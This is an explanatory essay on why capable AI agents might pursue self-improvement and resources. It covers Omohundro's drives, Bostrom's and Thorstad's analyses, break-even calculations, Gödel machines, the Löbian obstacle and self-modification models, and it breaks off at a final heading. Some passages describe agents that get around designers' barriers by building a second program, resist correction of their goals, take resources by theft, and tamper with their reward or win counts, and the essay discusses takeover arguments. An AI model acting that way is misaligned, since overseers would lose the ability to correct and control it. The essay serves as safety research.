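# Self-improvement and resource acquisition as convergent goals of capable agents

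## What the claim says and the terms it needs

An agent whose only goal is to win chess games has a reason to want a faster processor, even if nobody built that desire into it. It could search more positions before each move, and deeper search wins more games. The same processor would help an agent whose goal is to prove theorems or run a warehouse cheaply. Instrumental convergence is the general thesis that agents with very different goals will share some of their means, because some means help with nearly every goal. Self-improvement and resource acquisition are two of the means that writers on AI most often name, along with staying switched on and keeping one's goals unchanged.

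The chess player comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) imagines a robot whose only goal is to win as many games as it can against good players. The robot would benefit from more computing power, better search algorithms, and money for chess books and tutors. He adds that it would also have a reason to break into computers and rob banks, because its goal puts no negative weight on theft. He needed an innocuous goal so that any harm would have to come from the means. He had already used the example in a 2008 conference talk, which Self-Aware Systems (2009) published as *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives*. The previous speaker had discussed military robots and suggested that some listeners might be wishing for chess machines instead, and Omohundro told them that chess machines could do harm too.

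A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps with something else it wants. For the robot, winning is a final goal and the processor is an instrumental one. For a collector of old computers, the processor might be a final goal, so the label depends on the agent rather than the object. Here, an agent "wants" something if it picks its actions by how well they bring that thing about, whether or not it feels anything.

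In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives examples of final goals much stranger than chess, such as counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculating digits of pi forever and making paperclips. His orthogonality thesis holds that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what it could ultimately want. If that is right, an observer who knows only that a system is intelligent can infer very little about its final goal. The observer might still trust the designers to have installed the goal they intended, or expect roughly human motives if the system began as a copy of a human brain. When neither is possible, the observer has only instrumental goals to predict from, which is why Bostrom cares about them.

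Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) calls such tendencies "drives" and defines them as tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom dislikes the word because it suggests an inner urge that people feel and sometimes resist. He points out that most people file tax returns, which avoids trouble that would interfere with many of their other aims, but nobody would normally say they have a drive to do so. Filing taxes still fits Omohundro's definition of a drive. Building a system that leaves other people's computers alone does not refute Omohundro, because he expects careful design to be able to counteract a drive. A system that shows no such tendency may never have had it, or training may have suppressed it, and often we can't tell which from its behaviour alone.

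Self-improvement is a change an agent makes to its own software, hardware or successor that makes it better at reaching goals. Resource acquisition is gaining control of compute (computing power), money, energy, matter, access or time beyond what its makers or users gave it. An agent can do one without the other. A robot that rewrites its search routine has improved itself without acquiring anything. If it empties a bank account, it has acquired a resource but is no better at its task until it spends the money. Getting itself a faster processor would do both. Omohundro uses "self-improvement" more narrowly, for an agent's redesign of itself from the ground up, and classes better algorithms as "efficiency", whereas the definition here counts them as self-improvement.

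### Improvement as a process and as a motive

The idea of machines that improve machines is much older than the argument about drives. In a 1959 report, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, the statistician I. J. Good wrote that people could set a good enough machine to work on designing an even better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. His best-known version came in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this result an intelligence explosion. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that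 it is docile enough to tell them how to control it. Many quotations leave out this condition, though Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* includes it.

Recursive self-improvement is the current name for the process. Each improved system makes the next improvement, to itself or by building a successor.

Good's argument is about what a machine could do, and it doesn't require the machine to want anything. In an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he described people educating a machine, teaching it how it was built, and then asking it to design a larger and far more economical one. He saw motive as a possible obstacle, because a selfish machine might not want to replace itself with a much better one. His remedy was to let it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger.

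In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers makes this gap between ability and motive an explicit condition. He reconstructs Good's reasoning as a series of steps from AI at human level, to AI above it, to AI far above it. The series depends on his proportionality thesis, which holds that a gain in intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the returns shrink instead, so that a 10 per cent gain yields 5 per cent in the next generation and 2.5 per cent in the one after, the series may peter out. Even if proportionality holds, Chalmers claims only that very great intelligence will arrive "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops a system from exercising an ability it has. Some defeaters are situational, such as a war or a shortage of energy. Others are motivational, and Chalmers considers these the most likely.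 People might decide not to build such systems, and the systems might be disinclined to create successors.

An agent could have the ability to improve itself or the desire to do so, either without the other. Claims about one do not carry over to the other, though much current discussion treats them as the same.

An AI can work on improving a model because a user asked it to, with no visible motive of its own. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer gives a small example in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026). As an ordinary user, he asked an AI to train the largest language model it could from scratch in its environment, and afterwards to improve the result. The AI trained the model after a single prompt, then tried various improvements with some success, although the resulting model was far weaker than the AI that made it.

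A system can come to improve itself in at least three ways. People can order it to, as Conitzer did. Developers can reward improvement in training, for instance by scoring a system on how much faster it makes its own code. The system may then keep improving its code out of something like habit, or come to treat improvement as a final goal. Or a system with some other task can choose to improve itself because it expects to do that task better afterwards. The argument about drives concerns only this third case, in which the system chooses improvement as a means.

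The three can look alike from outside, but in principle they differ in when the behaviour stops. Suppose three chess robots each rewrite their search routine. One that acts purely on its owner's order should stop when the owner withdraws the order. One that training has rewarded for rewriting may carry on even when no game depends on it. One that rewrites the routine as a means to winning will do so only when it expects to win more games as a result. Real systems may well mix the three, which makes the cause of their behaviour harder to identify than in this example.

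The term "recursive self-improvement" has no settled meaning. In October 2026, Conitzer joined a working group at an event held by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit. The group had to specify the conditions under which recursive self-improvement should go ahead, and its members soon found that they had to be clearer about what they meant, such as whether the term covers a process in which people still carry out some of the steps while AI speeds up the rest. Conitzer thinks this already seems to be happening. Either answer would help define the process but leave open whether any system has a motive to take part.

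### From useful to pursued

Bostrom's statement of the instrumental convergence thesis has become the standard one. He claims that, for a wide range of final goals and situations, attaining certain things would raise an agent's chances of reaching its goal, which implies that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things. His word "implying" links a claim about what is useful to agents with a claim about how they are likely to behave.

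Bostrom's reason for the step is that a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise the instrumental reasons it has. That seems right, but an agent that recognises a useful means also has to weigh it against whatever else it cares about before deciding to use it.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad divides the thesis into three claims. Goal Realization is the claim that certain means would raise an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, across a wide range of goals and situations. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those means. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is the claim that these agents would be likely to pursue them to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded.

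Money shows how much these claims differ. It helps people get many of the things they want, so Goal Realization is plainly true of it. Most people also pursue it to some extent. But Thorstad says he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Very few people seek total and permanent control over everyone else. He thinks this is partly because they expect to fail, but also because most would not find such control appealing.

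Given the same chance to rob a bank, Omohundro's chess robot takes it. Omohundro and Thorstad agree that money is useful. But the robot values only chess, so any useful means is worth taking if it helps the robot's chess more than it hurts it. Thorstad has several goals, and some of them count against the robbery. The crux is what else a capable agent would value besides the goal that the resources serve, and how strongly. That depends on how people build and train the agents, so a definition cannot settle it.

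The argument that AI poses an existential risk depends on the strongest of the three claims, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Thorstad works from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's version of that argument. Carlsmith argues that it will become feasible to build powerful AI agents, that there will be strong incentives to do so, and that building them with the right goals will be much harder than building superficially attractive ones with the wrong goals. Some of the misaligned systems will then seek power over people, and this will grow into the complete disempowerment of humanity, which would be an existential catastrophe. An AI that takes somewhat more computing time than its users allotted would be an instance of Goal Pursuit, but it would fall far short of disempowering humanity. Thorstad concludes that the leading arguments, informal and mathematical, do not establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

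Thorstad quotes several later authors who define instrumental convergence as usefulness alone, and who then assume or argue separately that pursuit follows. Two people can therefore both accept "instrumental convergence" while one of them means only that money is useful. Agents might also pursue resources without calculating that they are useful, for example because training rewarded it. Goal Pursuit could then be true even if the inference from Goal Realization fails.

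### The formal vocabulary

Mathematical versions of these claims use a small set of terms from decision theory and from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. A state is a description of the agent's situation at one moment, such as the position on the board and the hardware in the robot. An action is what the agent can do in a state, and a policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. The expected utility of an action is the average of those numbers, with each outcome weighted by its probability given the action:

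EU(a) = Σ P(outcome | a) × U(outcome)

A reward function is similar but works one step at a time. It assigns a number to each state, or to each action in a state, and the agent aims for a large total over time. The discount rate sets how much less a later reward counts than an earlier one. At a discount rate of 5 per cent per game, the value of a win is multiplied by 0.95 for each game the agent has to wait for it.

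The chess robot illustrates all of these. Suppose it has time for 100 games, earns a reward of 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, and wins half its games. Installing a faster processor takes as long as ten games and raises its chance of winning to 60 per cent. The policy of playing on has an expected total of 50 wins, while the policy of upgrading first has an expected total of 54 from the remaining 90 games, so the robot upgrades. With time for only 40 games, the totals are 20 for playing on and 18 for upgrading, so it plays on. Discounting can have the same effect as a short horizon. Over 100 games, with a discount of 1 per cent per game, upgrading is still slightly better, at 32.3 against 31.7. At 5 per cent it is clearly worse, at 7.1 against 9.9. Even though this robot cares only about chess and has no scruples, whether it should want the faster processor depends on how long it expects to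 play and how much it discounts future wins.

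## The argument from having a goal to wanting self-improvement and resources

The chess robot evaluated a processor that was already on offer, but Omohundro wants to show that a capable agent would seek upgrades and resources without being offered them. In his 2008 talk, he uses a broad definition of an intelligent system: one that tries to accomplish some goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. The definition applies whatever the goal is, and whether engineers built the system from neural nets, theorem provers or genetic algorithms.

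### From a goal to a change in oneself

Omohundro first argues that a powerful system can change its own software and hardware, and that such a change affects its whole future, so a good one can be worth far more than any single good action. For example, a good move helps a chess robot win one game, but a faster search routine helps it in every later game.

A bad change would also last for the rest of the robot's existence. If a rewrite subtly altered its goal, the robot would spend all that time pursuing something it does not now want. Omohundro infers that the agent would study itself in detail before changing anything, though whether study could give it enough assurance is a separate, hard problem.

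The agent would also want to make its goals explicit. Designers may leave a goal implicit in a complicated program, but an agent that foresees later versions of itself making further changes would want those versions to know what the changes are for. As an example of how a goal could change, Omohundro imagines an agent that loves books and acquires the goal of burning them, through a mutation or at the suggestion of an arsonist. Stating the goal also settles trade-offs. For a robot that plays both chess and checkers, a utility function specifies how much of one is worth how much of the other. The wording of the goal also matters, because a robot whose goal is to maximize its internal count of wins can simply add to the count without playing chess. It would have no reason to improve its search routine, though it might want a counter that can hold larger numbers.

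Designers might try to block self-improvement by denying the system access to its own code or by making it averse to changing itself. Omohundro thinks both would fail against a capable enough agent, because it would treat any barrier to its goal as a problem to solve. If it couldn't modify its code, it could write a new layer of software on top and improve that. If it were averse to changing itself, it could build a second program to do the forbidden computations.

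This step is weaker than the ones before it. In Omohundro's example, the agent is averse only to editing its source code, so it can get around the aversion by creating a second program. An agent that assigned a large negative value to the existence of any more capable version of itself, however it was created, would gain nothing by doing this. Designers may find such an aversion very hard to specify, but that is a separate problem from the agent wanting to defeat it. Getting around a barrier also takes time and effort, and an agent that takes these into account will do it only if the improvement is worth more.

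The last part of the argument concerns resources. Omohundro names space, time, matter and free energy (energy available to do work), and reasons that an agent with more of these can do more of almost anything. His earlier paper, *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), names four drives: efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. Efficiency ranges from better algorithms and data compression to physical structures built with atomic precision. Resource acquisition leads to competition and rapid physical expansion. Efficiency and resource acquisition can address the same shortage, since an agent short of energy can waste less of it or acquire more. Taking resources from others, as the bank-robbing chess robot does, may not be worthwhile when they can resist.

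*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"*, a blog post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems research project, rejects the chess example. It argues that a chess program searches a space of moves that its programmers defined, and that the program's goal has no meaning outside that space. With more computing power the program will examine more positions, but it will never consider robbing a bank, because that is not a chess move.

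That is correct about ordinary chess programs, which have long played better than any person without trying to acquire resources. The post accepts that a program whose search included actions beyond the board could find the tactics Omohundro describes, but dismisses this case as begging the question. It does not beg the question, because people build such systems for ordinary purposes. The AI that trained a language model at Conitzer's request, for example, could run programs on a computer, so its available actions included training and modifying software. The objection does show that Omohundro's argument requires more than great skill in a narrow domain. The agent must also be able to represent its own hardware and software as things its actions can affect.

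### Bostrom's list and its exceptions

Bostrom's 2012 list overlaps heavily with Omohundro's, but he attaches more exceptions to it. The entries relevant here are cognitive enhancement, technological perfection and resource acquisition.

Bostrom argues that cognitive enhancement, meaning an increase in rationality or intelligence, tends to improve an agent's decisions and so its chances of reaching its goal, and that many kinds of information are useful for the same reason. In formal models, the value of a piece of information is the amount by which it raises the expected utility of the agent's best decision. Suppose a scouting report would raise the chess robot's chance of winning its next game from 50 to 60 per cent by telling it which opening to choose. The report is worth a tenth of a win, but it would be worth nothing if the robot would play the same opening whatever the report contained.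 In these models the value is never negative, because the agent can always ignore what it learns. Bostrom warns that the models leave out agents that care about knowledge or ignorance for its own sake, and agents whose minds others can read.

Bostrom's exceptions are substantial. Knowledge and intelligence take time, storage and processing, so an agent may prefer less of them. A sea squirt larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and digests part of its own brain. An agent with reliable expert advice may also have little need for its own intelligence. A chess robot that could consult a much stronger program before every move would gain almost nothing by improving its own search, though it would have a reason to protect its access to the program. But Bostrom thinks an agent would value cognitive enhancement very highly if its goals were fairly unbounded and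 it were in a position to become the first superintelligence, with a decisive advantage over everyone else.

Technological perfection means finding more efficient ways to turn inputs into whatever the agent values, including faster algorithms and building methods that use fewer resources. Here too, the agent has to consider the time, effort and resources needed to develop a technology, learn to use it and fit it in with what it already has. Efficiency also depends on whose goals it is measured against. Mechanised looms made textile production more efficient, but Bostrom says handloom weavers may have had good instrumental reasons to oppose them. Even a "singleton", his word for an agent with no serious rivals, might leave a technology undeveloped because it foresees no use for it, discounts the future too heavily to invest in it, or fears that the technology would threaten its own stability.

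Bostrom argues that a superintelligence could use far more than a modest amount of resources. People gather more than they need largely for status and influence, which a machine without a society might not care about, but the machine could still use extra computing power to run faster and for longer, and extra matter to make backups and defences. Acquiring resources would also take less effort once an agent could build a spacecraft that copies itself. It would need only one successful launch, because the copies would go on gathering resources and copying themselves. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use distant matter to compute better plans for that planet, or to guard it.

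Much of the argument for acquiring resources depends on the agent having mature technology and no rivals. Bostrom says that agents that can't easily gather and convert resources may often find that doing so isn't worth the investment. A late starter may also find that competitors have already taken everything within reach. He admits that the reasoning becomes complicated, in ways not yet fully understood, for an agent unsure whether other superintelligences exist. His case for unlimited acquisition is therefore about a very unusual agent, and it applies to weaker ones only to the extent that the benefits of acquiring resources outweigh the drawbacks for them.

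### When a change pays for itself

For example, an agent with 1,000 hours that makes 1 unit of something an hour will make 1,000 units if it only works. If it instead spends the first 100 hours improving itself, making nothing meanwhile, and then works 1.5 times as fast, it will make 1,350 units in the remaining 900 hours. It gains 350 units by improving itself first, even though it places no value on improvement for its own sake.

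In general, let H be the hours left, c the hours the change takes and m the factor by which it multiplies the rate of work. At a starting rate of 1, the agent makes H units without the change and m(H − c) with it. The change pays when

m(H − c) > H, which rearranges to H > mc/(m − 1).

The right-hand side is the break-even horizon. With c = 100 and m = 1.5, it is 150/0.5, or 300 hours. An agent with 200 hours left would make 200 units by continuing to work and only 150 by changing itself, so it has no reason to change. The starting rate cancels out, so the horizon is the same for slow and fast agents. If the same 100 hours produced only a 10 per cent gain, the horizon would rise to 1,100 hours.

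The same calculation applies to resources. If the agent spends the 100 hours acquiring a second machine that works at half the agent's speed, its output also rises by a factor of 1.5, and the break-even point is the same. The result would be the same whether the agent bought or stole the machine, unless the calculation took into account the agent's goal or the risk of being caught.

The agent with 1,000 hours should make the change before it starts work, because each hour of delay reduces its total output by half a unit. If it could repeat the change, each time spending another 100 hours to multiply its hourly output by 1.5 again, it should continue for as long as it has more than 300 hours left. It would spend 700 hours on seven improvements and 300 hours on its actual task, and would make about 5,126 units. Someone watching for the first 700 hours would see it do nothing except improve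 itself. Real improvements are unlikely to keep taking the same time and giving the same gain. If each one takes longer or helps less than the last, the agent will stop sooner.

An agent with a limited goal may have no reason to improve itself. Suppose it wants 800 units by the end of its 1,000 hours and places no value on any beyond that. It will have them after 800 hours of ordinary work, or after about 633 hours if it improves itself first, so either plan succeeds. The agent does have a reason to improve itself if its work might be cut short. If there is a 10 per cent chance that its owner will stop it at 700 hours, ordinary work yields 790 units on average, while improving first still yields 800. But if the change itself has a 5 per cent chance of leaving the agent unable to work at all, improving first yields only 760 on average, and the agent does better without the change.

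Bostrom gives a harder case, in which an agent with a limited goal still keeps using more resources. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips can make them, then use more resources to check that there really are 32 and that each meets the specification. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but an agent that maximises expected utility will keep checking as long as it has nothing better to do and the checks use up nothing it values. It would eventually stop if each check used up even a little of something it valued, or if 99.9 per cent certainty were enough. Whether a capped goal restrains an agent therefore depends on details that "make 32 paperclips" doesn't specify.

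Discounting can remove the motive here, as it did for the chess robot. For the agent with 1,000 hours, the threshold is a discount rate of about 0.4 per cent an hour. Above that rate, the change is not worth making however long the agent expects to last, because the 100 hours of lost work outweigh all the later gains.

An agent that discounts the future may never stop acquiring resources. Bostrom considers one that discounts at a constant exponential rate and could send out another probe 100 million years from now. The probe's benefits are worth almost nothing to the agent today, but discounting shrinks the value of the resources it would use by the same factor. The decision therefore depends on the delay between using the resources and getting the benefits. An agent that discounts heavily will pass up projects with slow returns at any date but still pursue quick ones, such as taking idle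 computing time that it can use at once.

### Circular preferences and the pressure to maximise

These calculations all assume the agent is a consistent maximiser, but real systems may have preferences that conflict or shift. Omohundro expects capable agents to make their preferences consistent, because acting on inconsistent ones wastes resources.

Omohundro's example is a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. Starting in Memphis, the traveller drives to Chicago, then to New York, then back to Memphis. If each drive uses 10 litres of fuel, the traveller uses 30 litres to end up in the same place. A dealer who noticed the pattern could charge a fee at every stage. Omohundro says an agent is exploited when it loses resources with no compensating benefit by its own values. He then appeals to the expected utility theorem, which grew out of John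 von Neumann's work in economics. He reads it as showing that an agent is open to this kind of exploitation unless it behaves as if it were maximising expected utility, with probabilities that it updates on evidence.

Markets and natural selection remove only the weaknesses that some competitor is already exploiting. A self-improving agent could look for all its possible weaknesses in advance, so Omohundro expects it to come closer to the economist's ideal of a rational agent than any animal or company, provided that removing the weaknesses doesn't take too many resources.

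That proviso matters because repairing an inconsistency can take more effort than it saves. Bostrom observes that agents with inconsistent probabilities lose little if they never meet a clever bookmaker or simply refuse to bet, and that they save effort by leaving the inconsistency alone. By the break-even formula, an agent that spends 100 hours repairing its preferences to avoid wasting 1 per cent of its output needs more than 10,000 hours to make up the time. Quite serious inconsistency can also persist under competition. Companies in fierce competition still make board decisions by vote, although with three directors and three options, a majority can prefer the first option to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first, even when each director's preferences are perfectly consistent.

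An agent can also see a repair to its preferences as a loss. Suppose the traveller breaks the circle by reversing one preference, and now prefers Memphis to Chicago. The traveller will then spend fuel to get from Chicago to Memphis, even though the original preference was for Chicago.

The argument also has a mathematical gap, because the usual version of the theorem needs four conditions and the threat of a sure loss supports only three. The fourth, continuity, rules out an agent that would pay a penny to avoid any chance of a particular disaster, however small the chance. Such an agent may spend money unwisely, but no known series of trades guarantees it a loss. Exact maximisation over a detailed picture of the world also takes more computation than any machine could supply, so a real agent can at best approximate it. The exploitation argument supports only the modest conclusion that capable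 agents will tend to drop their most harmful inconsistencies in the situations they meet most often.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah (2018) argues in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* that even if an agent maximised expected utility perfectly, this would not show that it pursued goals in the sense that worries people. Any behaviour maximises some utility function, such as one that assigns 1 to that behaviour and 0 to anything else. A robot that only twitches maximises a function of this sort, and so does the traveller if it values the round trip. The theorem does not limit what the utility function can be about, so without further assumptions it rules out no behaviour.

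*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, grants that his argument is technically sound but objects that it misses a connection between coherence and goals. Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that the pressure to be coherent pushes agents towards goal-directed behaviour without guaranteeing it. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* likewise accepts that any behaviour is consistent with coherence, but holds that coherent strategies waste less. For example, an agent that already cares somewhat about reaching Memphis will get there more reliably if it stops driving in circles.

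Grace's point seems right for an agent that already cares how things turn out. The twitching robot doesn't, so it has no waste to cut. Shah thinks people will probably build goal-directed systems, but he thinks the reasons to expect this come from what people want from AI and how they build it, not from any theorem about consistency.

Omohundro's basic argument assumes less than the theorem does. The agent in the worked example improved itself because it wanted more units, cared about later hours, and had enough hours left. It could have had circular preferences about cities and still made the same choice. But it did have to care about future results. A chess robot that cared only about making each move as its teacher would have, and not about winning, would have no reason to install the faster processor, even with 1,000 hours to play.

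## How an agent could tell that a change to itself is an improvement

The break-even formula assumes the gain from a change is known, but a real agent would have to work out whether there is a gain before making the change. The strictest policy would be to change nothing without a mathematical proof that the change helps. In *Gödel Machines*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003) designed a theoretical computer that follows this policy.

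### A machine that waits for a proof

The Gödel machine's initial software has two parts. One deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning program, good or bad. The other searches for proofs. The machine's goal is to maximize a utility function, typically its total expected reward from now until the end of its life. The function also penalizes time spent computing.

The proof searcher reasons from axioms, which are statements it takes as true. They describe how the hardware changes state, what resources each operation uses, what the designers know about the environment, the rules of arithmetic and probability, and the utility function. They also describe the machine's starting software, including the searcher itself. A program can contain a full description of itself without circularity, just as some programs print their own code.

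The searcher looks for a pair: some code that would rewrite the machine, and a proof about that code. Before the machine runs the code, the proof must arrive at what Schmidhuber calls a target theorem:

utility of making this rewrite now > utility of keeping the current software and searching on

Once the searcher has proved this, the machine switches to the new code, which may replace any of the software, including the searcher. The searcher doesn't have to calculate either utility exactly. For example, to justify doubling the speed of a subroutine, it may be enough to prove that making the change takes a negligible part of the machine's lifetime.

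Schmidhuber calls such a rewrite globally optimal because the proof compares it with searching on, which includes every better rewrite that the searcher might find later. If waiting for one of those had higher expected utility, the target theorem would be false and could not be proved from true axioms, so the machine would not make the rewrite. But the rewrite is optimal only relative to the utility function, axioms and searcher that the designers supplied. It need not be the best program that exists, and the machine may never find a rewrite.

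One of Schmidhuber's examples is a machine with a life of 100 years that spends the first 10 building itself faster hardware. By the break-even formula, this is worthwhile if the hardware speeds up its work by more than about 11 per cent, and the machine would have to prove that it will. The machine might also prove that it should become more stupid. If all its reward comes from pressing one lever as fast as possible, it may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. It can change its utility function too, but only after proving that the change is better according to the old one.

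Because the machine requires proof, it must pass over some real improvements. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The time needed to find a proof is a more practical limit. The searcher tries out programs that generate proofs and gives each a share of time that shrinks with the program's length. If the programming language has 10 instructions, a program 20 instructions long gets a share of 1 in 100 billion billion, so the search could take roughly 100 billion billion times as long as running that program alone. Schmidhuber correctly describes the search as having an optimal order of complexity, but that measure ignores constant factors like this one. The machine could later speed up its searcher, but it would first have to use the slow one to find a proof that the change is an improvement.

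### Trusting a successor that reasons the same way

The proof is harder when a rewrite replaces the searcher, because it must also cover the rewrites that the new searcher will approve. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem in a 2013 paper on "tiling" agents. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Abram Demski, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport explain that a set of properties tiles if an agent with those properties has no motive to change them. The properties then repeat from one version to the next, like tiles on a floor.

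Yudkowsky and Herreshoff add the Vingean principle, which requires the old agent to be able to trust the new one without predicting what it will do. A chess robot that could predict every move of a stronger successor would already play as well as the successor, so a weaker robot has to rely on general facts about how its successor chooses. In *Vingean Reflection* (2015), Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares ask how an agent can reason reliably about future versions of itself that are far more intelligent than it is.

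Suppose a robot acts only when it has proved, in some formal system T, that the action is safe. It is considering whether to build a faster successor that uses T and follows the same rule. The obvious argument is that the successor will act only when T proves the action safe, that whatever T proves is true, and that the successor's actions will therefore be safe. But the robot accepts only what it can prove in T, so it needs T to prove the middle step. For any particular statement X, that step is:

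if T proves X, then X is true

Löb's theorem severely limits this step. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) discusses the theorem as a trap for systems that reason about their own proofs. T can prove the conditional only for statements that T can already prove outright. If T could prove it for "0 = 1", T would also prove that 0 = 1. So the robot can't approve the successor's reasoning in general. The robot would have to prove for itself that each of the successor's actions is safe, which is the work it wanted the successor to do. Because of this problem, called the Löbian obstacle, the robot can't prove by this route that the successor is safe, even if it is.

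The robot could give its successor a weaker formal system that T can prove reliable. The successor would have to do the same for its own successor, so each generation could prove less than the one before. Another remedy is to change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) traces the obstacle to a few standard assumptions about knowledge and belief, such as the assumption that an agent always knows what it knows. Most formal models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy use logics with these assumptions, and these logics become inconsistent once the agent can form sentences about its own knowledge. The paper offers two replacement logics that avoid the problem.

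A third remedy is to give up certainty. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, though he did not prove that probabilistic agents would trust their successors. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) requires only approximate trust over a limited period. This is much closer to how engineers work, but small risks accumulate over many changes. If each of 1,000 changes independently has a 99.9 per cent chance of leaving the goal intact, the chance that they all do is only about 37 per cent.

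Demski and colleagues prove some tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility. In one, the agent chooses its whole policy in advance. Any policy that involves self-modification has a counterpart that behaves the same way without it, so if utility depends only on behaviour, the agent has no reason to prefer the modification. They call this result unsatisfying because an agent that makes every decision in one calculation never has to trust a later self. They also prove a version for an agent that decides one action at a time, but only by assuming that its separate decisions will not work against each other, which is a large part of what trust was supposed to establish. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that the older results cover only restricted decision procedures, such as those of agents that aim for a threshold of acceptability.

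The Löbian obstacle is a serious problem for an agent that insists on proof before changing itself, but it gives no reason to expect that an agent willing to take risks would leave itself unchanged.

### Judging a change by the right goal

An agent also needs a standard for judging a change's results, and the change may affect that standard. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) models agents that can replace their policy or their utility function at every step. In the paper's example, a generally intelligent agent plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward between 0 and 1 after each move. It discovers a bug that lets it submit a command instead of a move. The command replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1.

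Whether the agent submits the command depends on how it values the future. A "hedonistic" agent rates each future by the utility function it will have then. It submits the command, because afterwards it will rate everything as perfect. It then has no reason to play good chess, and in the worst case it cares only about surviving to enjoy its perfect ratings.

An "ignorant" agent judges the future by its current utility function, but it predicts that it will keep acting as it does now even if it modifies itself. A command to modify itself doesn't change this prediction, so the agent may or may not submit it. Such an agent can ruin itself by accident, like a Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its own computer.

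A "realistic" agent also uses its present utility function, but it correctly predicts how its changed self would behave. It foresees that the changed self would stop trying to win, which is bad by its present standard, so it leaves its utility function alone. Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every later policy it adopts will do equally well in the situations it reaches. Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had reached a similar conclusion for agents that change themselves only when they expect a strict gain. Everitt and colleagues' proof also covers agents that choose arbitrarily between equally good options.

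Omohundro's claim that agents will protect their goals therefore holds for an agent that foresees what a change would do and judges it by the goal it has now. If the designers gave such an agent the wrong goal, it will resist their attempts to correct it. If they meant its goal to develop as it learned, it may turn itself into an agent that no longer learns. The theorem also shows only that the agent will protect its utility function, not the information that goes into it. A realistic chess agent might still tamper with the chess program so that it reports wins that never happened.

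The theorem has a more basic limit as a guide to self-improvement. It applies to an agent that already makes the best possible choice every time, so no change could improve its choices. An agent that could choose better must sometimes choose badly now, and it may also choose badly when deciding how to change itself.

### How small errors can grow

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, keep Everitt's model but drop the assumption of perfect rationality. Their most worrying case is an agent with accurate knowledge whose choices can fall short of the best one by up to a small amount ε in total discounted utility.

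The agent can gain at most 1 unit of utility per step. It multiplies the value of each later step by a discount factor γ, so the most it can have to look forward to is 1/(1 − γ) units. Now suppose that it plans a change to itself that will cost it δ units, counted from step t onwards. Seen from the first step, discounting shrinks that loss to γ^(t−1) × δ. As long as this is no more than ε, the agent may go ahead. By step t, the expected loss can therefore be as large as:

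min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ))

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the agent's future can be worth at most 100 units. The possible loss starts at 0.1 units, grows to about 0.27 after 100 steps and 15 after 500, and reaches the full 100 before step 700. By then the agent may have turned into something that achieves nothing of its original goal, even though none of its choices looked more than 0.1 units worse than the best one when judged from the start. Heavier discounting makes the loss grow faster. If the agent could not modify itself, the same margin of error would never put more than 0.1 units at risk in this way.

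Tětek and colleagues also consider agents with limited knowledge that always make the best choice by their own standard. Such agents may have a slightly wrong utility function or slightly wrong beliefs about the world, or may discount the future too heavily. They can lose utility, but the possible loss does not grow with time, because they judge every future version of themselves by the same slightly wrong standard and never adopt one that does worse by it.

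A loss that doesn't grow can still be large. With γ = 0.99 again, an error of 0.001 in the utility function causes a loss of at most 0.2 units out of 100, while the limit for an error of 0.001 in the agent's probabilities at each step is about 18 units. The choice between the two sorts of flaw would still depend on how long the agent will run.

These limits describe worst cases. Tětek and colleagues construct agents that come close to them, but don't claim that a typical agent would. They also assume that the agent can change itself in any way at any time and that nobody corrects it. The agent loses at most ε as judged by its own values at the start, because it gives the distant future little weight. The damage matters to people who care about the distant future and included the discount only to make the calculations manageable.

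### Testing instead of proof

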